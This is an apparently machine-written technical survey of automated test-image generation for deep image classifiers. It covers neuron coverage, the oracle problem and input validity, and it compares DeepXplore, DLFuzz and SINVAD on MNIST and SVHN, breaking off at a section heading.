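# Generating test images that expose failures in deep image classifiers: requirements and trade-offs

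## What a test generator for image classifiers must do

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a class, such as a handwritten digit or one of a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Nobody writes their rules by hand; instead, a training procedure fits their many numerical weights to labelled examples. A test generator is a program that automatically produces new images meant to make a particular classifier, called the classifier under test, fail. Developers use it to find mistakes before the classifier is used in a car or a clinic, and they can study the failing images or retrain the classifier on them.

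### What the classifier returns

For each image the network computes one score per class. Its last layer, usually a function called softmax, puts the scores between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, write $f_y(x)$ for the score that image $x$ gets for class $y$, so that the prediction is

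$$f_{pred}(x) = \arg\max_y f_y(x).$$

A digit classifier might give an image a score of 0.70 for "4", 0.25 for "9" and 0.05 in total for the other eight digits, so it predicts 4. Altering the image until "4" and "9" score the same puts it on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. Many test generators use these scores to guide the search, because the gap between the top two gives a rough estimate of how far the search still has to go.

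The softmax function does not tie a network's scores to how often the network is wrong, so a score of 0.70 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance of being right. Separating a network's correct predictions from its confident mistakes on unfamiliar images is still a research problem, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) addresses.

### Why test-set accuracy leaves failures unseen

Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of labelled images held back from training that it classifies correctly. This figure is useful only if error on those images is a good estimate of error on future ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption under conditions close to the most favourable possible. It repeated the original collection procedures of two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet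 (photographs in 1,000 classes), and ran existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

One might suspect that researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the models with the highest original accuracy tended to lose least. Recht and colleagues blame slightly harder images instead: when they kept only the easiest candidates from their new pool, the old accuracies came back almost exactly. More recent numbers show the same gap. *Fast and Useful* (2026) reports a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, that scores 77.1% on its own validation images from 100 ImageNet classes, 66.1% on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 21.1% on sketches and 4.3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that its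 compilers picked because a classifier got them wrong. (This network saw only 500 training images per class, so the figures say little about the best classifiers of 2026.)

Average accuracy also doesn't show which images a classifier gets wrong. A classifier with 95% accuracy may err on one image in twenty more or less at random, or on nearly everything photographed at dusk. This second pattern is called hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging the failing subsets often do not match developers' metadata, so nobody knows to check them. According to *CIFA* (2026), such subsets can arise in face analysis where illumination, pose or background interacts with demographic attributes. The test set may also share the training set's defects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) observes that ImageNet's collection process favoured iconic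 views of a single object. A network can do well on such pictures by exploiting regularities of the dataset.

### Any image of the right size gets an answer

A program can make test images far faster than people can collect them, but a classifier will return a label for any image the program makes, even a meaningless one. Ordinary software has preconditions. For example, a function that computes the square root of a positive number should raise an exception when it receives a negative one. A neural classifier checks only the image's height, width and number of colour channels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car and returns the name of an animal. The classifier doesn't crash, so the tester gets no warning that the input was meaningless. For that reason,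 Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that an apparent failure may come from a change in what the image shows rather than a weakness in the classifier.

A search that rewards only misclassification can drift far from realistic images. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1888}$, different images. Nearly all of them look like static, and the reward does not keep the search among the few that look like digits.

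A wrong answer by itself is therefore cheap, and a useful generator has to meet four requirements:

1. Each image is a valid input with one determinate class, so that people recognise it and agree on what it shows.
2. The classifier's prediction differs from that class.
3. The failures vary, so that a hundred of them teach more than one does.
4. The cost is bearable, both in computing time and in the hours people spend labelling.

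Other lists of requirements differ slightly. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares generators on fault-revealing capability, naturalness, diversity and efficiency. Duan and colleagues ask for tests that stay close in meaning to the original image, differ from one another and reveal many faults even in highly accurate models. The requirement for the image itself is the hardest to define, because "natural", "close to the original" and "valid" are different properties, and a generator can do well on one and badly on another.

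### The oracle problem

Let $O$ be the correct labelling, so that $O(x)$ is the true class of image $x$. Dunn and colleagues define a failing test as one for which

$$f_{pred}(x) \neq O(x).$$

The classifier predicts a class for a new image almost immediately, but nobody has a program that gives the correct class. Anyone who did would not need to train the classifier. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining a new image's correct class without asking a person. People can label images, but a search may go through thousands of candidates to find a single test.

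A generated image usually inherits its class from a seed, which is a starting image or latent vector whose class is known. The generator changes the seed by a limited amount. Dunn and colleagues write the change as a function $t(x,p)$, where $x$ is the seed and the parameter $p$ determines the change. They add a similarity constraint that should allow $p$ only if $O(t(x,p)) = O(x)$, where $O$ gives the correct class. For pixel changes, $t(x,p) = x + p$, and a common constraint is $\|p\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, so no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. If the classifier's prediction $f_{pred}(t(x,p))$ differs from $O(x)$ for any allowed $p$, the result is a failing test, found without anyone having to inspect the image.

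The logic holds as long as the constraint preserves the image's class, but someone picks $\epsilon$ by hand, and no theorem guarantees that the class is preserved. A tiny $\epsilon$ is fairly safe, but it limits the search to one kind of fault, oversensitivity to tiny pixel changes. Dunn and colleagues describe a classifier that tells castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy. Exposing that fault requires changing the sky, which a tiny $\epsilon$ doesn't allow. A looser constraint can expose such faults, but it makes it less certain that the image still belongs to its original class.

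Some generators work without $O$. They may count a failure whenever the prediction on the new image differs from the prediction on the seed. Duan and colleagues do this in one of their settings, but state that such a change is not definitively an error. Alternatively, generators may use differential testing, which counts a failure when two or more models disagree on the same input. If the image has one correct class, at least one of the disagreeing models must be wrong, but it may not be the model under test. If the image has no correct class, the disagreement is not evidence of an error. Differential testing also misses mistakes that all the models share.

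### Validity, label preservation and realism

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently assign it one of the task's classes, and they later asked 220 human assessors to judge validity. A generated image must also preserve its label, meaning that people judge it to still belong to the class of its seed. A true misclassification is a valid, label-preserving image that the classifier gets wrong.

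Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, illustrate the difference with three images that all count as misclassified digits. One is still clearly a 9, as intended, and the classifier is wrong. Another is clearly a digit, but not the intended one. The third is not a digit at all, so the failure condition has no correct class to compare the prediction with.

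Suppose the seed was a 4 and the search closed its open top until everyone reads it as a 9. If the classifier answers "9", the generator records a failure although the classifier is right. If the classifier answers "7", it is wrong, since $O(x)$ is now 9. The image still does not count as a true misclassification, because the label inherited from the seed, 4, is also wrong, and only a person could have found that out.

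Realism is different from validity. MNIST digits all have a black background, so a 9 on mottled grey is unrealistic for that dataset, but it is valid because it is still a 9. A hasty scrawl halfway between 4 and 9 may be realistic handwriting yet have no determinate class. In the human evaluation for *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) measure whether the label survived, how realistic the image looks, and how often the judges were unsure. They also remark that cartoon-like images are arguably not valid tests even when the object is recognisable, which is stricter than Riccio and Tonella's definition. The looser definition seems better for counting errors, since a recognisable object has a correct class however odd the drawing. Realism then helps in judging whether the classifier will ever encounter such an image in use.

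Human judgement is slow, so testers often add a validator, which automatically checks whether generated images are valid. The validator may be unable to tell whether a valid image of a 9 was generated from a 4.

### Generative models and their latent spaces

Small pixel changes keep every test close to an existing image. To create tests that differ more, many test generators search inside a generative model, a network trained to produce images resembling its training data.

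Such a model turns vectors of numbers into images, and its latent space is the compressed space of these vectors. One ImageNet model used by Maryam and colleagues has vectors of 128 numbers, while the classifier takes in 150,528 pixel values per image. A short step in latent space can change the pose, style or colour of the whole object, which a bounded change to each pixel cannot do. It can also change the class, and a path from the 4s to the 9s passes through images that are not clearly either digit.

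A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder maps an image to a probability distribution and draws a latent vector from it, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. This makes the latent space smooth, meaning that neighbouring vectors give similar images. The encoder lets a test generator start from a real image with a known label. VAEs also reconstruct images unlike their training data badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a validator. A variant called VQ-VAE replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a learned codebook before decoding.

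In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks improve by competing: a generator makes images from random vectors, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generated images often look more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable, and the generator may produce images with little variety. A standard GAN has no encoder, so the seed is usually a random vector. A conditional GAN also takes the desired class as input, and the tester assumes that the generated image belongs to that class.

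A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to images step by step until little else is left. To make a new image, it starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this in a compressed latent space to save computation, and Stable Diffusion takes a text description as guidance. The images can be very realistic, but generating them is slow. Maryam and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds per MNIST image for a VAE and about 961 milliseconds for Stable Diffusion, a difference that matters a lot when a search generates thousands of candidates.

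### From seeds to true misclassifications

Between a seed and a true misclassification there are several places to lose an image, and a product keeps track of them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{true misclassifications} = {} & \text{seeds tried} \\
& \times \text{share correctly classified at the start} \\
& \times \text{share then misclassified} \\
& \times \text{share of those valid} \\
& \times \text{share of those label-preserving}
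\end{aligned}
$$

Each share is calculated from the images that passed the previous step, and each seed gives at most one test. Seeds that the classifier already misclassifies are excluded, because the search did not contribute to those errors.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 seed images correctly, and the search changes its prediction for 450 of them. If 80% of the 450 resulting images are valid, and half of the valid ones keep their seed's true label, 180 are true misclassifications. A paper that reported only the 450 changed predictions would overstate the yield by a factor of 2.5, and people would have to inspect all 450 images to find the 180.

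Suppose the tester allows larger changes (again with invented numbers). Every correctly classified seed now leads to a misclassification, but only 60% of the results are valid and 30% of those keep their label. The yield is 1,000 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 162. The success rate of the search has doubled, but the yield has fallen and the tester has 900 images to inspect. The factors change together because a larger step towards another class makes both the classifier and people more likely to change their answers.

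Results vary in practice. Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with two starting step sizes, one ten times the other, and had two people assess each image. The table shows what happened to 100 seeds in two of their experiments. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Experiment | Correct at the start | Then misclassified | Valid | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE, small step | 99 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
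| MNIST, VAE, large step | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| SVHN, diffusion model, small step | 95 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| SVHN, diffusion model, large step | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |

On MNIST, the share of preserved labels fell from 100% (of only two images) to 49% with the larger step, which was still well worth using. On SVHN, the larger step eliminated most of the yield. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all their models that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. This is consistent with these mixed results, but it offers little reassurance to someone testing a classifier for house numbers, such as those in SVHN.

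The product also doesn't measure variety. The 180 true misclassifications could all be thick-stroked 7s classified as 2s, a single defect found repeatedly, or they could have dozens of causes. Testers need a separate measure to tell how varied the failures are. Early tools used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a threshold. A common choice now is the average distance between pairs of images on a perceptual scale such as LPIPS. This distance measures how different the images look, but two images that look quite different may still be misclassified for the same reason.

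Variety can pull against validity as well. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation, which moves each latent vector $w$ of a GAN towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1.$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and lower values give more typical images. On MNIST, going from no truncation to $\psi = 0.6$ raised the share of candidate tests that people accepted as valid from 44% to 80% and cut the number of seeds needed per valid test from about 46 to 23. The valid images also became less varied, with the average LPIPS distance between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. An adaptive schedule, which lowers $\psi$ step by step until a seed becomes usable, may avoid this trade-off. It reached 60% validity with a distance of 0.252, both higher than without truncation. But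 each percentage is based on 25 candidates, so the difference between 44% and 60% is only four images.

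## DeepXplore and DLFuzz: small pixel changes guided by neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because no test can find a bug in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) adapts this idea to neural networks by counting activated neurons instead of lines, because a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks tested. The same lines do the arithmetic for every image, and the learned weights decide the outcome. The paper's tool, also called DeepXplore, alters the pixels of a seed image until several classifiers disagree about it, favouring changes that activate neurons no earlier test has activated.

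### Neuron coverage

A neuron takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, applies a simple function and passes on a single number. It counts as activated when that number exceeds a threshold $t$. For a network with neurons $N$ and a set of tests $T$, neuron coverage is

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : out(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all $x$", but the text and the algorithm need only one.)

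Take an invented network of six neurons and two test images, with these outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

With $t = 0$, image A activates four of the six neurons, for a coverage of 0.67. Image B also activates four, but only neuron 3 is new, so the pair reaches 5/6, or 0.83. With $t = 0.5$, both images activate only neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 0.33 and image B does not increase it.

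The choice of threshold matters just as much in real networks. At $t = 0.75$, ten random test images covered between 26% and 33% of the neurons in three small MNIST classifiers, and at most 1.5% in three ImageNet classifiers. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images left 42% of the neurons in the smallest network, LeNet-1, uncovered. By contrast, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and it reports misbehaviour even after coverage was complete in its own experiments.

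To show how neuron coverage could help find mistakes, Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier of faces and cars in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Ordinary photographs seldom activate both, so a test set without clowns would not reveal that the classifier mistakes a red-nosed face for a car. But neuron coverage as defined above would not reveal this gap either, because a photograph of an ordinary face covers the nose neuron, a red car covers the other, and adding a clown would not change the score.

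### How DeepXplore makes a test

DeepXplore needs at least two classifiers for the same task and a seed $x$ that all of them assign to the same class $c$. It picks one classifier $j$ at random and tries to turn it against the rest. If $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that classifier $k$ gives to class $c$, the first part of the objective is

$$obj_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c].$$

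This grows when classifier $j$ loses confidence in $c$ while the others keep theirs. The second part is the output $f_n(x)$ of a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and the tool maximises the two together:

$$obj(x) = obj_1(x) + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

A larger $\lambda_2$ puts more effort into new neurons and less into disagreement.

DeepXplore maximises the objective by gradient ascent on the pixels, with the weights held fixed. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective, just as training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on a fixed set of images. It then moves the pixels a step in the direction that increases the objective, and repeats this until classifier $j$ disagrees with the others. Then it saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves to the next seed. The method requires full access to the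 internals of every classifier.

Left alone, gradient ascent would alter every pixel separately and produce something like static. DeepXplore therefore edits the gradient before each step, using one of three constraints:

- Lighting: every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average gradient.
- Occlusion: only the pixels within one small rectangle change, and the tool chooses where to put it.
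- Blackout: several tiny squares become darker, to imitate dirt on a camera lens.

These constraints restrict the kind of change but not its size. A modest change in lighting leaves a digit readable even though it alters every pixel's value. But the only other limit is the permitted range of pixel values, so the tool can also brighten the image until the digit fades into the background, or place the rectangle over the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

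With 2,000 seed images per classifier and the lighting constraint, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each MNIST classifier and more than 1,960 for each ImageNet classifier. With the best step size, it found the first disagreement on a laptop in about 0.2 seconds for MNIST and about a second for ImageNet.

Disagreement gets harder to find as the classifiers become more alike. Pei and colleagues compared LeNet-1 with slightly altered copies. The search took an average of 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. Pei and colleagues accept that the tool cannot find a mistake all the classifiers share, but they think this matters little in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their MNIST experiment is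 not very reassuring, since it used three networks from one family, all trained on the same 60,000 images.

### DLFuzz: one classifier instead of several

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second classifier. It borrowed from fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps those that reach new code. DLFuzz counts a failure when the classifier's predictions for the mutated image and the seed differ.

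The objective again has a part for failure and a part for coverage:

$$obj = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i.$$

Here $c$ is the score for the original class, the $c_i$ are the scores of the $k$ runner-up classes, and the $n_i$ are the outputs of $m$ neurons that DLFuzz selects for activation. By default $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10. When a mutated image raises coverage and is still close to the original, DLFuzz adds it to a list and later mutates it again, so one seed can lead to several failures.

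Guo and colleagues ran both tools on the six networks from the DeepXplore study, with 20 images for each network. On LeNet-1, DLFuzz found 47 failures and DeepXplore found 20. On average across the networks, DLFuzz found 339% more failures, with changes 90% smaller. It was also about 20% faster, except on ResNet50, where it had to select its targets from some 94,000 neurons and took 16.7 seconds per failure, compared with DeepXplore's 10.5.

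Coverage, though, was only 2.9% higher on average, which suggests that the extra failures came from the part of the objective that rewards misclassification. Guo and colleagues also tried four rules for choosing which neurons to target: those that earlier tests had activated often, those they had activated rarely, those with the largest weights, and those close to the activation threshold. All four rules raised coverage by similar amounts, and the first did slightly better than the rest. Because that rule targets neurons that are already covered, its result casts doubt on whether targeting contributes much to covering new ones.

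### What a distance limit buys and what it costs

With no other model to consult, DLFuzz depends on the mutated image keeping the class of its seed. For this reason it limits the $\ell_2$ distance between the two images, which adds up the pixel changes $p_i$ over the whole image instead of looking only at the largest, as an $\ell_\infty$ limit does:

$$\|p\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels of an MNIST image to change by 0.1. This adds a faint haze over the digit and gives an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An $\ell_2$ limit of 2.8 allows the same haze, but it also allows seven pixels to change from black to white (a distance of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$), which may be enough to close the top of a narrow 4.

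Neither number measures whether an image still shows the same class, and the limit solves the oracle problem only when it is very tight. DLFuzz keeps a mutated image as a new seed only if its $\ell_2$ distance from the original is below 0.02. Failing images could be further from the original. On LeNet-1 their average distance was 0.28, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 failing images and found none that had changed class. They were checking their own tool, but the result is believable because the changes were so small.

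Such a tight limit also rules out harmless changes. No reader would notice a digit moved one pixel to the right, but the move breaks an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 because pixels along the digit's edges switch between black and white. A thicker pen or a different slant breaks it too. A test under this limit therefore checks only invariance to tiny pixel changes, and its result doesn't reliably indicate how well a classifier reads unfamiliar handwriting.

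DeepXplore's constraints allow larger changes, so they also test invariance to lighting and dirt. But the tester can be much less sure that a changed image still belongs to its original class. Neither tool checks whether its images still resemble the inputs the classifier was built for.

### How many of the tests resemble the training data?

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) added such a check afterwards in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third coverage-guided tool, DeepConcolic, which combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis. Each tool generated tests for four MNIST classifiers and four classifiers for SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz on 500 seeds from each dataset, and DeepConcolic on a single seed for up to 12 hours.

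The check was a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. For each test it estimated the probability of reconstructing the image, and Dola and colleagues called the image invalid if that probability fell below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that best separated digits from pictures of clothing (for MNIST) or from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles (for SVHN). On average the VAE rejected 42% of the tests, with large differences between tools:

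| Tool and constraint | Share rejected, MNIST classifiers |
|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | over 90% for all four |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% and 63% for two, under 1% for the other two |
| DeepXplore, blackout | under 1% for all four |
| DLFuzz | 36–46% for three, under 1% for the fourth |
| DeepConcolic | 100% for all four |

An "invalid" image here is one that the VAE scores as unlike the training images, though people may still recognise it. DLFuzz's developers could read all 366 of their images, yet the VAE rejected more than a third of the tool's images for most MNIST classifiers. A faint speckle that no reader minds may be enough to make an image improbable. The result also depends on the generative model used. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. The 42% can reasonably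 be read as the share of tests unlike the training data, which is probably higher than the share that people could not recognise. Human ratings of these tools' images are a better guide to the second share, and can also be used to check the VAE, which later work calls DAIV.

The finding is a problem for neuron coverage whichever meaning one uses, because neurons count as covered whether the VAE accepts or rejects the image that activates them. Dola and colleagues took the first 100 accepted and the first 100 rejected DeepXplore images for LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. The accepted images covered 36 neurons and the rejected ones 35. Together they covered 42, so a tester could raise coverage from 69% to 81% by adding images the classifier was never meant to handle.

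They then extended the comparison to all eight classifiers, the three tools and four versions of coverage. In 72% of cases, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones. That figure overstates the problem somewhat because DeepConcolic produced no accepted tests, so its rejected tests always counted toward the 72%. Without DeepConcolic, the published tables show the same result in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), most of them from DeepXplore. The two groups of tests also differed in size, and larger groups tend to cover more. In a quarter of cases, however, rejected tests raised total coverage by more than 10%, which is a real distortion for anyone using coverage to decide when to stop testing.

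### Adding a density term to the search

A check at the end throws images away after the search has paid for them. Dola and colleagues also put the VAE into the search itself. They kept DeepXplore's objective and added the VAE's estimate of how probable the image is:

$$obj(x) = obj_{DeepXplore}(x) + \lambda \, p(x \mid \mu_{\hat x}, \sigma_{\hat x}),$$

where $\mu_{\hat x}$ and $\sigma_{\hat x}$ are the mean and spread that the decoder produces for each pixel. The gradient now pulls towards disagreement, new neurons and familiar-looking images at once. The tool saves an image only if the classifiers disagree on it and its probability is above the cut-off.

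With 200 seeds per dataset, the extended tool produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests as plain DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. For LeNet-1, the count rose from 1 to 29. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, even though runs on SVHN took longer overall. Neuron coverage was at least as high as with plain DeepXplore for all eight classifiers.

This is a clear gain in efficiency, but the same VAE was used to guide the search and evaluate the results, and nobody looked at the images. The new term also does not ensure that the label stays correct, since a 4 that has turned into a clean 9 is a very probable MNIST image. Preferring probable images also conflicts with the original purpose, because it makes the search less likely to reach images such as the clown with the red nose, an improbable face that anyone can recognise as a clown.

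### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

*DeepXplore* justifies its coverage term largely by the variety it adds to the test images. Pei and colleagues ran their tool on 2,000 MNIST seeds three times, with the term switched on ($\lambda_2 = 1$) and off ($\lambda_2 = 0$). The term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and their measure of diversity by 7% to 30%, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They consider this a good trade because many of the lost disagreements might have been repetitions of one fault.

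But their measure of diversity was the average distance between each generated image and its own seed, which doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from one another. The experiment also used only the lighting constraint, under which a larger distance means a larger change in brightness. So the result is little evidence that the coverage term found more kinds of fault.

A second experiment gives coverage somewhat better support. Pairs of MNIST images from the same class shared an average of 74 of their roughly 84 activated neurons, compared with only 46 for pairs from different classes. The set of active neurons is evidently related to what an image shows. Low coverage is therefore a plausible sign that a test set omits whole classes, but testers want to know much more than that.

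Researchers soon questioned whether higher neuron coverage helps find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that looks for misclassification. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) examined the link by retraining models on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, in their results, the models did not improve as coverage rose, and DeepHunter was less effective than projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that ignores coverage. PGD repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a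 fixed limit.

The most extensive test is by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took PGD and a second attack, Carlini-Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. To each they added a term that penalises a layer when a few neurons dominate it, so that more neurons pass the threshold. By varying the strength of this term and other settings they produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images, for six classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage were better in three respects:

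| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation | Results in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in causing errors | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Even spread of predicted classes | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Two automatic scores were proxies for naturalness, and an entropy measure from ecology was a proxy for the spread of predictions. The last row is perhaps the most damaging to the case for neuron coverage, because coverage was added to the search to increase variety. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes.

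Any extra term competes with the attack, so a lower success rate was to be expected. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements with its coverage term switched on. That still leaves open what the tester gains by including coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues stop short of calling neuron coverage useless. They report correlations rather than causes, and they warn against using coverage as the objective of a search.

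Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, defend coverage on different grounds, arguing that it differs from the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none, and nobody concludes that code coverage is broken. Likewise, a set of only adversarial images may find many errors but leave most normal inputs untested. On this view, a weak correlation with attack success does not undermine coverage as a measure of breadth.

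I think this defence of neuron coverage works, but it requires giving up the claim that coverage helps find failures, which is what DeepXplore and DLFuzz use it for.

 

Kim and colleagues argue that a measure of test breadth should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum. Thresholded neuron coverage meets all three conditions, but it is crude because it counts an output just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Neural Coverage, a criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the outputs vary, but it does not meet all three conditions. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues update the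 score only when it rises, but the result then depends on which pair comes first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing only the order of the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

Researchers still build on coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the approach. It describes the approach as assuming that more coverage makes errors easier to find, and it lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the open problems. Until someone establishes that relation, a high coverage figure cannot replace direct evidence that the failures are valid and varied. Some later generators measure variety directly in the images.

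## SINVAD and Feature Perturbations: searching inside a generative model

Searching inside a generative model can change a digit's slant or move a dog to a different spot, changes that a tight limit on pixel differences would rule out. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) uses a VAE to make such changes to small images. Dunn and colleagues use a large GAN for photographs, with a method that later work calls Feature Perturbations.

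### Searching a VAE's latent space

SINVAD's encoder $E$ turns a seed image $i_0$ into a latent vector, which has 400 numbers in the MNIST version. The search changes this vector, the decoder $D$ turns the changed vector into an image, and the search keeps or drops the change depending on the classifier's output.

Averaging two images of digits shows why this helps. If we average them pixel by pixel, both digits are faintly visible in the result. If we instead average their latent vectors and decode the average, $D(\tfrac{1}{2}E(i_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}E(i_1))$, we get a single figure with a shape somewhere between the two.

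Kang and colleagues first tried a search guided by surprise. An image is surprising if its activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer are unlikely, judging by the activations that the training images produce. If $LSA_N(i)$ is the surprise of image $i$ for classifier $N$, and $t$ is the level of surprise the tester wants, the search minimises

$$f(i) = |LSA_N(i) - t|.$$

SINVAD adds random noise to one element of the latent vector at a time and keeps the change if $f$ falls. The latent search produced images that looked like digits, while the same search run directly on the pixels reached a similar value of $f$ but produced images that looked like static. In 2020 the only evidence for this was a handful of examples that Kang and colleagues had inspected.

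To find misclassifications, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm with a different objective, again to be minimised:

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N_c(i) = N_c(i_0) \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N_c(i)$ is the predicted class. The algorithm starts with a population of vectors, each made by adding random noise to $E(i_0)$. In every round it keeps the vectors with the lowest $f$, combines parts of them and adds a little more noise. It needs only the predicted class, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

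Suppose the latent space had two dimensions and the seed, a 4, sat at (0.2, 1.0). A candidate at (0.9, 0.8) that the classifier still calls a 4 gets $f = \infty$. If the classifier calls the candidates at (1.4, 0.6) and (1.1, 0.9) a 9, they get 1.26 and 0.91, so the second is the better candidate. The search continues for vectors that are closer to the seed but still change the prediction, so it ends close to the decision boundary.

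Kang, Feldt and Yoo confirmed this in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) by measuring the gap between the classifier's top two scores. The gap was 0.06 for SINVAD's MNIST images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. On ImageNet-32 (ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels), it was 0.04 for SINVAD's images and 0.20 for ordinary ones.

The objective can also require two networks to disagree, which allows differential testing. In a small trial on SVHN house numbers, Kang and colleagues compared a nine-layer network with VGG-19, a standard network. They suggest that if many disagreements occurred on grey backgrounds, a tester could infer that one network has trouble with such backgrounds, but they call their results "far from conclusive".

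### What people saw in SINVAD's images

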